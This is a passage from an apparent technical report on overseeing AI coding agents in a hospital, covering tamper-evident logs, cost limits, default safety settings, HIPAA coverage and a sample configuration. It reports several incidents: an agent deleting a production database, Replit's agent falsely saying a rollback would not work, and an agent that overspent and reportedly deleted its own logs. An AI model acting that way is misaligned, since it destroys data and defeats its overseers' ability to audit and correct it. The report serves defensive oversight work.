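If someone alters record 50, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. But a person who controls the whole log could recompute every hash from record 50 onwards, or delete the latest records. The organisation needs to copy the latest hash regularly to a place that person can't change. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain for this purpose, but a separate account with locked storage would be enough for most hospitals.

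A hash chain can't show that the agent's computer failed to send an event or sent a false one. The database and cloud logs help because they come from other machines. If the database log contains a deletion with a trace ID but the agent's log has no matching session, the investigator knows that records are missing.

The use of activity logs as evidence is still unsettled. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has identified the integrity of audit trails as a gap and called for logs that agents can't tamper with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks agent developers to build the logging and the organisations that deploy agents to protect the logs.

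### The agent's own explanation

An agent's explanation of an accident can suggest where to look, but it isn't evidence of what happened or why. The model generates that explanation from the conversation in its context, and even a fluent one may have little to do with what led to the command.

At SaaStr, for example, Replit's agent incorrectly said that a rollback wouldn't work. It may have lacked information about what Replit could restore, so the error wasn't necessarily a lie. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that was still available.

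An agent's claim about recovery is easy to test by attempting a restore or asking the provider. If the agent says it changed only staging, the production database's log can show whether this is true. Its explanation of why it acted is much harder to check. For instance, no log could prove that the PocketOS agent really guessed its deletion would affect only staging.

The Singapore Consensus recommends recording an agent's reasoning as it works, including plans it rejects. Reasoning written before a command is better evidence than an explanation written after the damage, although it may leave out what influenced the model. Claude Code's export removes Claude's extended thinking, even from full copies of the model's requests and responses, so it wouldn't provide this reasoning.

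### Fuller logs and privacy

The details that make a log useful can also make it dangerous to keep, because a command may contain a password or a database query with a patient's name. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's local transcripts are unencrypted and contain whatever passes through a tool, including credentials. If the hospital copies this content to a central log, more people may be able to read it, and it may stay there for years.

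Anthropic advises customers to include commands in logs only if their collector is approved to hold such data. OpenAI recommends leaving out the text of requests unless company policy allows it, though the sample settings from its own use of Codex include that text. A hospital could reasonably decide differently from a software company, because the hospital's developers may paste patient details into a request while investigating a fault.

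A collector can remove sensitive text before storing an event, but the filter has to cover every copy. Recent versions of Claude Code put the developer's request in two fields, `prompt` and `prompt_text`, so a filter that removes only `prompt` leaves the whole request in `prompt_text`. Turning on logging for the text of requests also logs the text of Claude's replies, unless the administrator excludes them with a separate setting.

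If the hospital removes all command text from its logs, it protects the patients named in queries but can no longer see what the agent ran. It could instead mask names and passwords within commands, let only a few investigators read the full text, and delete that text sooner than the session ID, decision, target and time, which are much less sensitive. Those details still show when each developer was working and on what, so the hospital should tell staff that it keeps them and who can read them.

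## Cost tracking and spending limits

The telemetry that records an agent's commands can also record what the agent spends. None of the rules described earlier requires an organisation to keep cost records, but a sudden rise in spending can be the first sign that an agent is stuck in a loop or that someone has stolen a key.

### How the cost builds up

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about four characters in English. Input tokens are what the model reads, and output tokens are what it writes, including its reasoning. Output tokens cost several times more than input tokens, but a coding agent reads far more than it writes because the harness resends the whole conversation each time the model chooses its next step.

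Most of that text is the same each time, so providers cache the results of processing it, often for only a few minutes, and charge less when the next request begins with the same text. In the 23 sessions analysed in *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), cached input made up 94.75% of all tokens and output 0.36%.

Suppose the agent fixing our developer's migration takes 100 turns, and each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. The first request contains 2,000 input tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 200,000:

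```
2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10,100,000 input tokens
```

The finished conversation is only 200,000 tokens long, so the model has processed each token about 50 times on average. The table shows what this input costs at the Claude Opus 5.5 rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without caching: all input | 10.1 million | $4.00 | $40.40 |
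| With caching: new text, stored for five minutes | 0.2 million | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| With caching: repeated text | 9.9 million | $0.20 | $1.98 |

Caching cuts the total input cost from $40.40 to $2.98. If the model writes 500 tokens per turn, output adds another dollar in both cases. In Codex, at the rates OpenAI lists for GPT-6.2 Sol, the same input would cost 505 credits without caching and about 35 with it.

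The $2.98 figure holds only if the developer never leaves the session idle for more than five minutes. After a longer break just before the last turn, the provider would process all 200,000 tokens again, for $1.00 instead of about 5 cents. Session length affects the cost even more. A session of 200 turns costs $9.96 with caching, more than three times as much as one of 100 turns, unless the harness shortens the conversation along the way.

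Parallel agents multiply the cost because each one rereads its own conversation. Claude Code's agent teams are off by default, and Anthropic estimates that they use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the agents work in plan mode. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which could make the multiple much larger. A thousand copies of the 100-turn session would cost nearly $3,000 even with caching.

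An agent with cloud credentials can also start servers. The cloud provider bills for these separately, and they usually keep running after the agent stops.

### Claims about savings

A lower token count doesn't always mean a lower bill. *Context Has a Price* (2026) calculates the cost of a task as:

```
cost = U + cC + pO
```

U, C and O are the numbers of uncached input, cached input and output tokens. The formula treats the price of uncached input as 1, and c and p express the prices of cached input and output as multiples of it. For Opus 5.5, c is 0.05 and p is 5. A method that removes many cached tokens but adds a few output or uncached input tokens can therefore increase the total cost.

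For example, a tool might trim 20,000 tokens of old output from near the start of a 200,000-token conversation. Caching works only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same, so the provider must reprocess the remaining 180,000 tokens, which adds about 86 cents at Opus 5.5's rates. The shorter conversation then saves 0.4 cents per turn, so breaking even would take more than 200 further turns.

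Price cuts can be just as misleading. Cached input cost 75% less with Claude Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, but the cost per task rose 18%, from $3.14 to $3.69, in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis cited in *Fable 5.1 vs Fable 5* (Bray, 2026). The newer model wrote 140 million output tokens in those tests, compared with 83 million for the older one.

Vendors also overstate small results. The consultancy Convective advertises that tidying up code cut one team's "per-change AI cost" by 83%. Further down, Convective's *5 Ways Sloppy Code Inflates Your AI Bill* explains that the experiment compared input tokens for one change to one file, which fell from 159,564 to 27,360. The dollar saving could be quite different, and the tidying itself also costs money.

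### Estimates, attribution, alerts and hard limits

Cost tracking can mean four things. An estimate shows roughly how much a session or a team has spent, and attribution shows which person or project spent it. An alert notifies someone that spending has passed a threshold. A hard limit stops further work, so it's the only one that can contain spending when nobody is watching.

Claude Code's `/usage` command shows the estimated cost of the current session. The program calculates it on the developer's computer from list prices, so it leaves out any discount the hospital has negotiated. The estimate doesn't affect what Pro or Max subscribers are billed, because their plan already includes the usage.

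OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* likewise describes the dollar amounts shown next to credits as planning estimates and only the invoice as authoritative. The estimates and the invoice may also cover different periods, because a user's limit resets on the first of the month by default, while the invoice follows the contract's billing period.

The table shows what an administrator can see and what stops spending. The third tool, Vibe, is a coding agent from the French company Mistral. Mistral's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* describes its controls.

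| Tool and plan | Attribution | What stops spending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Team or Enterprise | By user and model, but only for usage beyond the seat allowance | The seat allowance. If the administrator lets people continue past it, limits for the organisation, a group or a person |
| Claude Code, Anthropic API account | By user | A workspace limit, if someone sets one |
| Claude Code through Bedrock or another cloud | By user only with telemetry or a gateway | The cloud provider's controls, or a gateway's limits |
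| Codex, ChatGPT Business | Usage reports for the workspace | An empty credit balance, or optional limits by seat type or user |
| Codex, ChatGPT Enterprise with credits | By user, product and model | Limits for users and an optional limit on spending beyond the purchased credits |
| Mistral Vibe | By workspace and model | A monthly workspace limit |

A gateway is a server that passes requests to the model provider and can count or refuse them on the way.

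OpenAI added the breakdown by user, product and model in June 2026 (OpenAI, *New usage analytics and updated spend controls for enterprises*, 2026). Owners of Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces can also set up alerts, but these don't stop usage (OpenAI, *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*). A team using Claude Code can build its own alerts from exported cost data. Claude Code exports this data every 60 seconds by default, and Anthropic warns that if the export fails, the agent keeps working without showing an error. An alert system should therefore also report missing data, which could otherwise be mistaken for low usage.

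Several of the hard limits have no effect until someone sets them. Anthropic describes API use as having "No hard stop" and charges the account for whatever it uses. By default, OpenAI doesn't limit what an Enterprise workspace spends after its credits run out, and OpenAI's *Managing credits and spend controls in ChatGPT Business* says that Business users also start without limits. If a Business owner turns on automatic reload and leaves the monthly recharge limit blank, the workspace can buy any number of credits.

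Administrators can also misread the "No limit" setting in ChatGPT Enterprise. For a workspace's extra spending, it means there is no cap, but for a group, it means the group inherits the workspace's default limit.

Even with a hard limit, a user may go slightly over, because OpenAI sometimes can't determine what a task costs until it finishes. Mistral rejects API requests once a workspace reaches its monthly cap, according to its *Usage limits*. This limits spending, but if the whole hospital shares one workspace, one runaway agent could leave every developer without the tool until someone raises the cap. Setting a limit for each person avoids this problem.

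Codex also has a token budget for a single session. *Rollout Token Budgets* (2026), a blog post, explains that Codex adds up the tokens used by all the agents in a session, reminds the model as the budget runs down, and aborts the current turn when it runs out. This works much better against a runaway agent than a monthly cap does. However, the feature is "under development and off by default" in OpenAI's *示例配置*, a Chinese-language page of sample settings. The budget also weights input and output tokens equally by default, although output tokens cost five times as much with GPT-6.2 Sol, so it limits spending only roughly.

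### Cases of runaway spending

Few cases are public, and most accounts are second-hand. In the best-sourced case, which is also the smallest, an agent wasted $1,000 in tokens over a weekend. Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing company Maxio, described it to Fortune in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) reports that Jenkins had set the agent's account to buy another $1,000 of tokens whenever it ran out. Automatic reload in ChatGPT Business would work in much the same way if the monthly limit were left blank.

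A much faster loss happened at an unnamed financial company. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, attributes the story to a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. An agent was checking an accounting ledger when it found a corrupted value, and the tool for handling the record failed. As the agent kept trying to correct the record, it made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, spent about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. A daily spending report would have shown the problem too late to stop it.

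In May 2026, an agent assigned to scan a hobbyist computer network started five large Amazon servers for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that the bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours and that Amazon later reduced it to $1,894. A token limit would have missed nearly all of this spending because it doesn't cover server charges. The owner needed a limit in the Amazon account, or a credential that couldn't start large servers.

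Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* that a Codex agent turned one prompt into 826 tasks. The $78,000 is the largest figure and the least certain, since it is an estimate rather than an invoiced amount. The agent also reportedly deleted most of its own logs, which would make the provider's usage records more valuable.

### Cost as a warning sign

These cases and some experimental evidence support using cost to detect loops. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models attempted 500 programming problems four times each. In the most expensive attempts, the agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files, but they were no more likely to solve the problem than in moderately priced attempts. Unusually high spending can therefore mean that an agent is stuck.

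It is hard to decide what counts as unusual because costs vary even between attempts at the same problem. On average, the most expensive attempt cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and token use for the same problem differed by up to 30 times. The agents' own predictions of their token use gave little warning, since they were usually too low and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

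Spending alerts are also hard to set for a whole team. According to Anthropic, Claude Code costs companies an average of about $13 per developer per active day, and less than $30 for 90% of users. An alert at $30 could keep flagging one developer in ten for ordinary work. The threshold also needs regular updates, since Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gave an average of $6 in mid-2025.

Attribution can help reveal a stolen credential. If a developer is on holiday and their key is running up charges, someone else probably has it. OpenAI restores lost credits when it confirms that someone misused a compromised account. But a thief who spends little may not stand out, and the bill doesn't show what else the thief reached with the key.

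Cost reports can also show use that nobody approved, such as an expensive model on a project that doesn't need it. They leave out usage from developers' personal accounts, because the provider bills those accounts instead. Managers can use cost attribution to hold each team accountable for its own budget.

A deletion, by contrast, hardly affects the bill. At Opus 5.5's rates, a turn that rereads 50,000 cached tokens and writes a 200-token command costs about 1.4 cents, whether the command lists a database's tables or drops them. No useful spending limit is low enough to block such a command, and a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS would be over before any cost alert arrived.

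A hard spending limit can cause damage if it stops an agent halfway through a change. Suppose the agent is moving a hospital's appointments to a new table one command at a time. If the budget runs out after the agent has deleted the old rows but before it has written all the new ones, neither table is complete. Running the migration as a single database transaction, which either finishes or has no effect, avoids this.

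### Limits on steps, time and deletions

Limits on steps and time work faster than most spending limits because they don't depend on billing data. A limit of 100 turns would keep the cost of the worked example to $2.98 plus the cost of output, and would also end a loop whose steps are too cheap to trigger an alert. But big jobs can legitimately take hundreds of steps, so a strict limit will interrupt some of them.

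A time limit stops a command that hangs, but it is less effective against a loop that spends money quickly. The accounting agent spent about $50,000 in under an hour, so a one-hour limit wouldn't have stopped it.

Providers also limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute. Anthropic gives the example of a company with 200 users and 20,000 tokens per minute for each user, or 4 million in total. The limit applies to the whole company, so one agent can use other users' share while they are idle. If all 4 million tokens were uncached input for Opus 5.5, they would cost $16 a minute, or $960 an hour.

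An hourly limit on destructive calls addresses the danger more directly than a spending limit, but its effectiveness depends on what the system counts. If it counts tool calls, the script that deleted 48,000 files would have counted as one, and so would `terraform destroy`. Any limit above zero allows the first such call, and a limit of zero is the same as a deny rule.

Counting deletions makes more sense when each one is small and only the total is dangerous, as when an agent removes old branches one at a time. A team could write a Claude Code hook that counts them and requires a person's approval after the fifth in an hour. But like other checks on a command's text, the hook would miss deletions inside a script.

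## Default settings compared with compliance needs

Claude Code and Codex both offer all the main safeguards against destructive commands, but only some are on by default.

### What a new installation turns on

The table shows how each tool starts, based on documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Control | Claude Code, November 2026 | Codex, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by a person | Available, but auto mode replaces most prompts in interactive sessions | On by default for commands that need to leave the sandbox |
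| Sandbox | Available but off | On by default, with network access off |
| Automated review | On by default on every plan | Available but off |
| Exported logs | Available but off | Available but off |
| Compliance records from the vendor | Restricted to Enterprise | Restricted to Enterprise and Edu |
| Hard spending limits | Seat allowance on Team and Enterprise. Available but off on API accounts | Available on Business and Enterprise, but mostly off |
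| Managed settings | Empty until an administrator writes them. Delivery from Anthropic's servers needs Team or Enterprise | Empty until an administrator writes them |

Both tools have all of these controls, and both protect new users from some destructive commands. Codex limits what a command can reach, while Claude Code uses a model to assess the command. With their default settings, both would at least have checked a request like the one that deleted the PocketOS database. Codex also recommends read-only mode in folders without version control, where deleted files are harder to recover.

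The claim is closer to the truth for a hospital, because a new installation sends no logs to its monitoring system and has no rules from its administrators. By default, both tools send approval requests to the person running the session or to a model, so neither provides the independent approver that DORA requires for changes at a bank.

File access is another weak point. The University of Vermont, in *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, warns that "Out of the box, Claude Code has no file restrictions configured". In auto mode, however, Claude Code shows a prompt the first time its file tools read something outside the project folder, and the developer can respond by blocking such reads in all later sessions.

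OpenAI changes Codex's default settings for its own staff. The configuration it published in May turns on Auto-review and log export, prohibits the mode without a sandbox, and requires everyone to log in through the company's workspace.

The table leaves out Cursor and GitHub Copilot because the safeguards described earlier for them are too few to rate either tool on every control.

### How Claude Code's default changed

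Claude Code originally asked before every file write and shell command, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes as "purposefully conservative". The default changed in stages during 2026:

- **24 March:** Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on the Team plan.
- **18–19 June:** Anthropic added blocks on destructive Git commands and on commands that tear down infrastructure, according to Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates*.
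- **10 July:** Auto mode became generally available.
- **14 August:** Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise and API customers still had to turn it on, as did those who reach Claude through Bedrock and similar services. Anthropic said this would give administrators time to review the change.
- **September:** Those customers' sessions still started in manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.
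- **By early November:** Anthropic had released version 2.1.283, which made auto mode the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider.

Unattended runs still start in manual mode, and so do sessions with older models that auto mode doesn't support. Sessions also start in manual mode at organisations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for health data, although developers there can switch to auto mode.

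Anthropic's tester study suggests that the new default is safer for a typical user. But the company recommends that people personally review Claude's actions during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its documentation says not to replace review with auto mode for sensitive operations.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, switches from auto mode to "accept edits" mode when a session touches production infrastructure, and checks each tool call by hand. "Accept edits" mode still lets Claude delete or move files inside the project folder without asking, whereas manual mode requires approval for those commands too.

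A new default can also create a compliance problem. An Enterprise customer that installed updates between September and early November, without changing any settings, could go from having people approve commands to having a model approve most of them. A bank could reasonably treat that as a change to its security parameters, and DORA requires independent approval for such changes.

The bank can prevent this by setting a starting mode in its managed settings. Developers can still switch to auto mode unless an administrator disables it with a separate setting, `disableAutoMode`. The bank should also control when it installs new versions, because Claude Code updates itself to the latest one by default. Anthropic offers a "stable" channel that runs about a week behind and a way to turn off automatic updates.

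On 9 November, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that tool calls made by mods no longer cause a permission prompt, even when the user has written an ask rule for them. Deny rules and the organisation's policy still apply. A company that relied on an ask rule would need to read the release notes to notice the change.

### What Anthropic's health-data contract covers

A hospital that lets a contractor handle patient data needs a business associate agreement (BAA), the contract that HIPAA requires for this. Getting one that covers Claude Code takes three steps, as Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans* explains:

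1. The hospital buys an Enterprise plan. Team and individual plans can't enable HIPAA.
2. The Primary Owner, who holds the highest role in the hospital's Claude account, accepts a standard BAA and enables HIPAA. The hospital can't reverse this from its settings.
3. The Primary Owner also applies the HIPAA configuration to Claude Code on developers' own computers. Only organisations with an Anthropic account team can currently get it, and the Primary Owner can't remove it later.

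If a hospital stops after the second step, its contract covers Claude's chat product, but it covers Claude Code only if the hospital also has zero data retention. Buying Anthropic's HIPAA-ready API doesn't add that coverage, because Claude Code isn't an eligible service there.

Even after the third step, coverage depends on how each developer runs the program. The table follows the list of covered features from Anthropic.

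| How the developer runs Claude Code | Does the BAA cover it? |
|---|---|
| In the terminal, signed in with the Enterprise account and connected directly to Anthropic | Yes |
| In the Code tab of the Claude desktop app | Yes |
| In the VS Code or JetBrains extension | No, although the extension works |
| Through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry or a gateway | No, although it works |
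| With an API key | Only if the organisation that owns the key has zero data retention |
| In a cloud session or the mobile app | Not available |

Using patient data in the extensions is probably the easiest mistake to make. A developer in VS Code has the same account and HIPAA configuration as a colleague in the terminal, but the BAA doesn't cover patient data in the VS Code session. No technical control stops the developer from using patient data there, so the hospital has to tell its staff not to.

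Some controls recommended earlier also fall outside the BAA. A database connector with a few fixed tools is easier to restrict than a shell, but the BAA doesn't cover data sent through connectors. It does cover terminal sessions, and Anthropic lists no exception for shell commands.

A similar conflict affects spending limits. Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs* describes a customer-run gateway that can cap each developer's spending by day, week or month. But sessions that go through a gateway aren't covered, so the hospital would have to use the limits in its Enterprise plan.

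The BAA also doesn't cover logs that the hospital exports to its own monitoring tools. If those logs contain patient data, the hospital is responsible for protecting them, and it may need a BAA with whichever company stores them.

Coverage under the BAA doesn't make a feature safe. The BAA covers Claude Code's mode for skipping permission prompts, which stays available under the HIPAA configuration unless the hospital turns it off. Anthropic says "Covered means only that your BAA applies", so a hospital could meet every condition of the contract and still let an agent delete its appointments table.

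### Why zero data retention rules out some models

Before the HIPAA configuration existed, a hospital could bring Claude Code under the BAA only through zero data retention, which is available to qualified accounts with Anthropic's approval. Even with zero data retention, Anthropic may still store data to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its automated safety checks.

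Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* explains that some of the company's most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5, require 30-day data retention on every platform as part of its safety work. "Covered" here refers to the retention rule, not the BAA. Because the rule conflicts with zero data retention, requests to these models from organisations with that arrangement return an error unless Anthropic has specifically authorised them.

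With the HIPAA configuration, Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days under the BAA, so the hospital can use these models. HIPAA lets a contractor hold patient data under a suitable agreement and doesn't require zero data retention.

The hospital therefore has to choose between zero data retention and the HIPAA configuration. Zero data retention leaves less patient data outside the hospital, which limits the harm if someone breaks into Anthropic's systems. But it prevents the hospital from using the restricted models or looking up its Claude Code sessions through the Compliance API, which holds 30 days of sessions under the HIPAA configuration.

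The HIPAA configuration also starts sessions in manual mode, while a hospital that relies only on zero data retention gets the default, auto mode. A hospital that needs to investigate accidents will probably prefer the HIPAA configuration with its own log export, because 30 days is short for an investigation.

### Why the gap exists

Vendors lack some of the facts they would need to set safe defaults. Only the hospital knows that `bookings-production` holds live appointments and can decide who may approve a change to it. Anthropic lets administrators describe their trusted systems and sensitive targets to the automated reviewer, and some of its block rules depend on those descriptions. This lack of information is the strongest explanation for the gap between default settings and compliance needs, but it doesn't excuse every unsafe default, because a vendor can tell that `terraform destroy`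 is dangerous without knowing anything about the customer.

Approval prompts also slow people down. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, and Anthropic says that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Both figures come from the vendor, and those users may have been more productive anyway. Still, a company selling autonomous work has a clear reason to move away from constant approval.

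Claude Code's sandbox is probably off by default because it breaks some ordinary tools, such as database drivers. Speed doesn't explain the default, since a sandbox can reduce the need for approval prompts. Codex's sandbox is on by default despite causing similar problems, so leaving Claude Code's off is a choice rather than a technical necessity.

Log export, by contrast, can't be on by default because the program needs an address to send the records to, and only the customer can supply one. OpenAI also warns that requests can contain source code and sensitive data, which a programmer working alone may not want to send anywhere. Large organisations have more reason to export logs. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company that gave Claude Code to all 550 employees, told Vorwerck that letting everyone build their own workflows without telemetry "would be very dangerous".

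Price also contributes to the gap. Anthropic sells its BAA for Claude Code and its compliance transcripts mainly to Enterprise customers, so a clinic with two developers on a Team plan can't use Claude Code with patient data under a BAA, whatever settings it chooses.

Anthropic's *Claude enterprise solutions* also lists OpenTelemetry monitoring as an Enterprise feature. But Anthropic's settings documentation explains how to turn on OpenTelemetry export in Claude Code and doesn't mention a required plan. The restriction may apply to other Claude products, and a smaller company could test the export before paying for an Enterprise plan.

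Finally, vendors say that responsibility is shared. They are right legally, because HIPAA binds the hospital however its tools are configured. Kunsman says the same of his own work: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." But the hospital's legal responsibility doesn't settle what the default should be. Many users never open the settings, so the vendor in effect decides for them.

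### The case for safer defaults

Vendors could require a person to confirm any irreversible remote action, such as deleting a database or a storage volume, and block such actions in unattended runs. Both companies already apply this principle in narrower cases. Claude Code checks `rm` commands aimed at the home directory even when the user has turned off permission prompts, unless the user disables that check too. Codex has a compulsory prompt for connector tools labelled as destructive.

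Anthropic also treats leaks more strictly than deletions. Sending secrets or code to an outside service is a "hard deny" by default, which means its reviewer should never approve it, even if the developer asks. A developer can, however, lift the block on `terraform destroy` by naming the action and its target. This is convenient for deliberately removing a test system, but it offers little protection against a mistake like Grigorev's.

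A compulsory prompt can only work if the tool recognises the deletion, which it may not do if the request is inside a script. People also miss dangers in prompts, so another prompt may achieve little. A prompt that appeared only for irreversible remote actions would at least be rare, but no study described here has tested one on developers, so its benefit is uncertain.

Infrastructure providers could protect data more reliably by delaying deletion by default, as Railway did after the PocketOS case. The delay works whether the request comes from an agent, a script or a person, and nobody has to recognise the danger in advance. Providers would pay to store deleted data for longer, and customers who must erase data immediately would need an exception. Those drawbacks seem small compared with losing a production database.

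### A minimum configuration for the hospital

The hospital has to combine controls from the agent's maker and its database host with several decisions that only its own staff can make.

| Who supplies it | Minimum for the booking software |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A BAA with the HIPAA configuration applied. A sandbox, an automated reviewer, managed settings and log export that the hospital can turn on |
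| Infrastructure provider | Its own BAA. Separate staging and production accounts, with a login for the agent that works only in staging. Deletion protection or delayed deletion, database logs, and backups that the agent's login can't delete |
| Hospital | A list of production systems and of people who may approve changes to them. A deployment system that rejects self-approval. Invented patients in staging, a protected log store, spending limits and regular practice restores |

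If the agent has only a staging login, it can repair the failing migration there, but a colleague has to approve the script before the deployment system runs it in production. The restricted login matters more than any setting in Claude Code because it still keeps the agent out of production when the reviewer misjudges a command.

The hospital also has to write the managed settings. A reasonable starting point for Claude Code is:

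```
{
  "forceLoginOrgUUID": "<the hospital's organisation ID>",
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true,
  "permissions": {
    "defaultMode": "default",
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable",
    "ask": ["Bash(npm run migrate *)"]
  },
  "sandbox": { "enabled": true },
  "autoMode": {
    "hard_deny": [
      "$defaults",
      "Never change or delete a production database"
    ]
  }
}
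```

The first setting makes developers log in through the hospital's organisation and blocks sessions that use an API key. The second makes Claude Code ignore permission rules set by developers or in projects, including any saved "don't ask again" choice for the migration.

Manual mode is confusingly named `"default"`. Developers can still choose auto mode for work in staging, which is reasonable because auto mode's reviewer may detect dangers that a tired person misses. According to Anthropic, the ask rule triggers a prompt before a migration even in auto mode. Nobody can use the mode that skips permission prompts.

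The `hard_deny` list adds production databases to the actions that the reviewer should never approve. The entry `"$defaults"` keeps Anthropic's built-in rules, so an administrator who adds a rule but leaves out this entry could weaken the protection. The reviewer must also recognise production databases, so the hospital should name its production systems in the reviewer's `environment` list.

To export events with the full text of commands, the hospital should add an `env` section with the first three telemetry settings listed earlier, the last of which is `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`. The hospital must add its collector's address, and it should filter patient details before storing the events. It also needs a sandbox exception for the migration, which probably can't reach the staging database otherwise. That exception is acceptable here because the agent's login doesn't work in production.

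An administrator should run `/status` on a developer's computer to check that Claude Code is using these settings. The forced login doesn't block sessions through Bedrock or another cloud provider, and Anthropic's BAA doesn't cover those sessions. The hospital has to block them by denying developers permission to use Claude in its cloud account.
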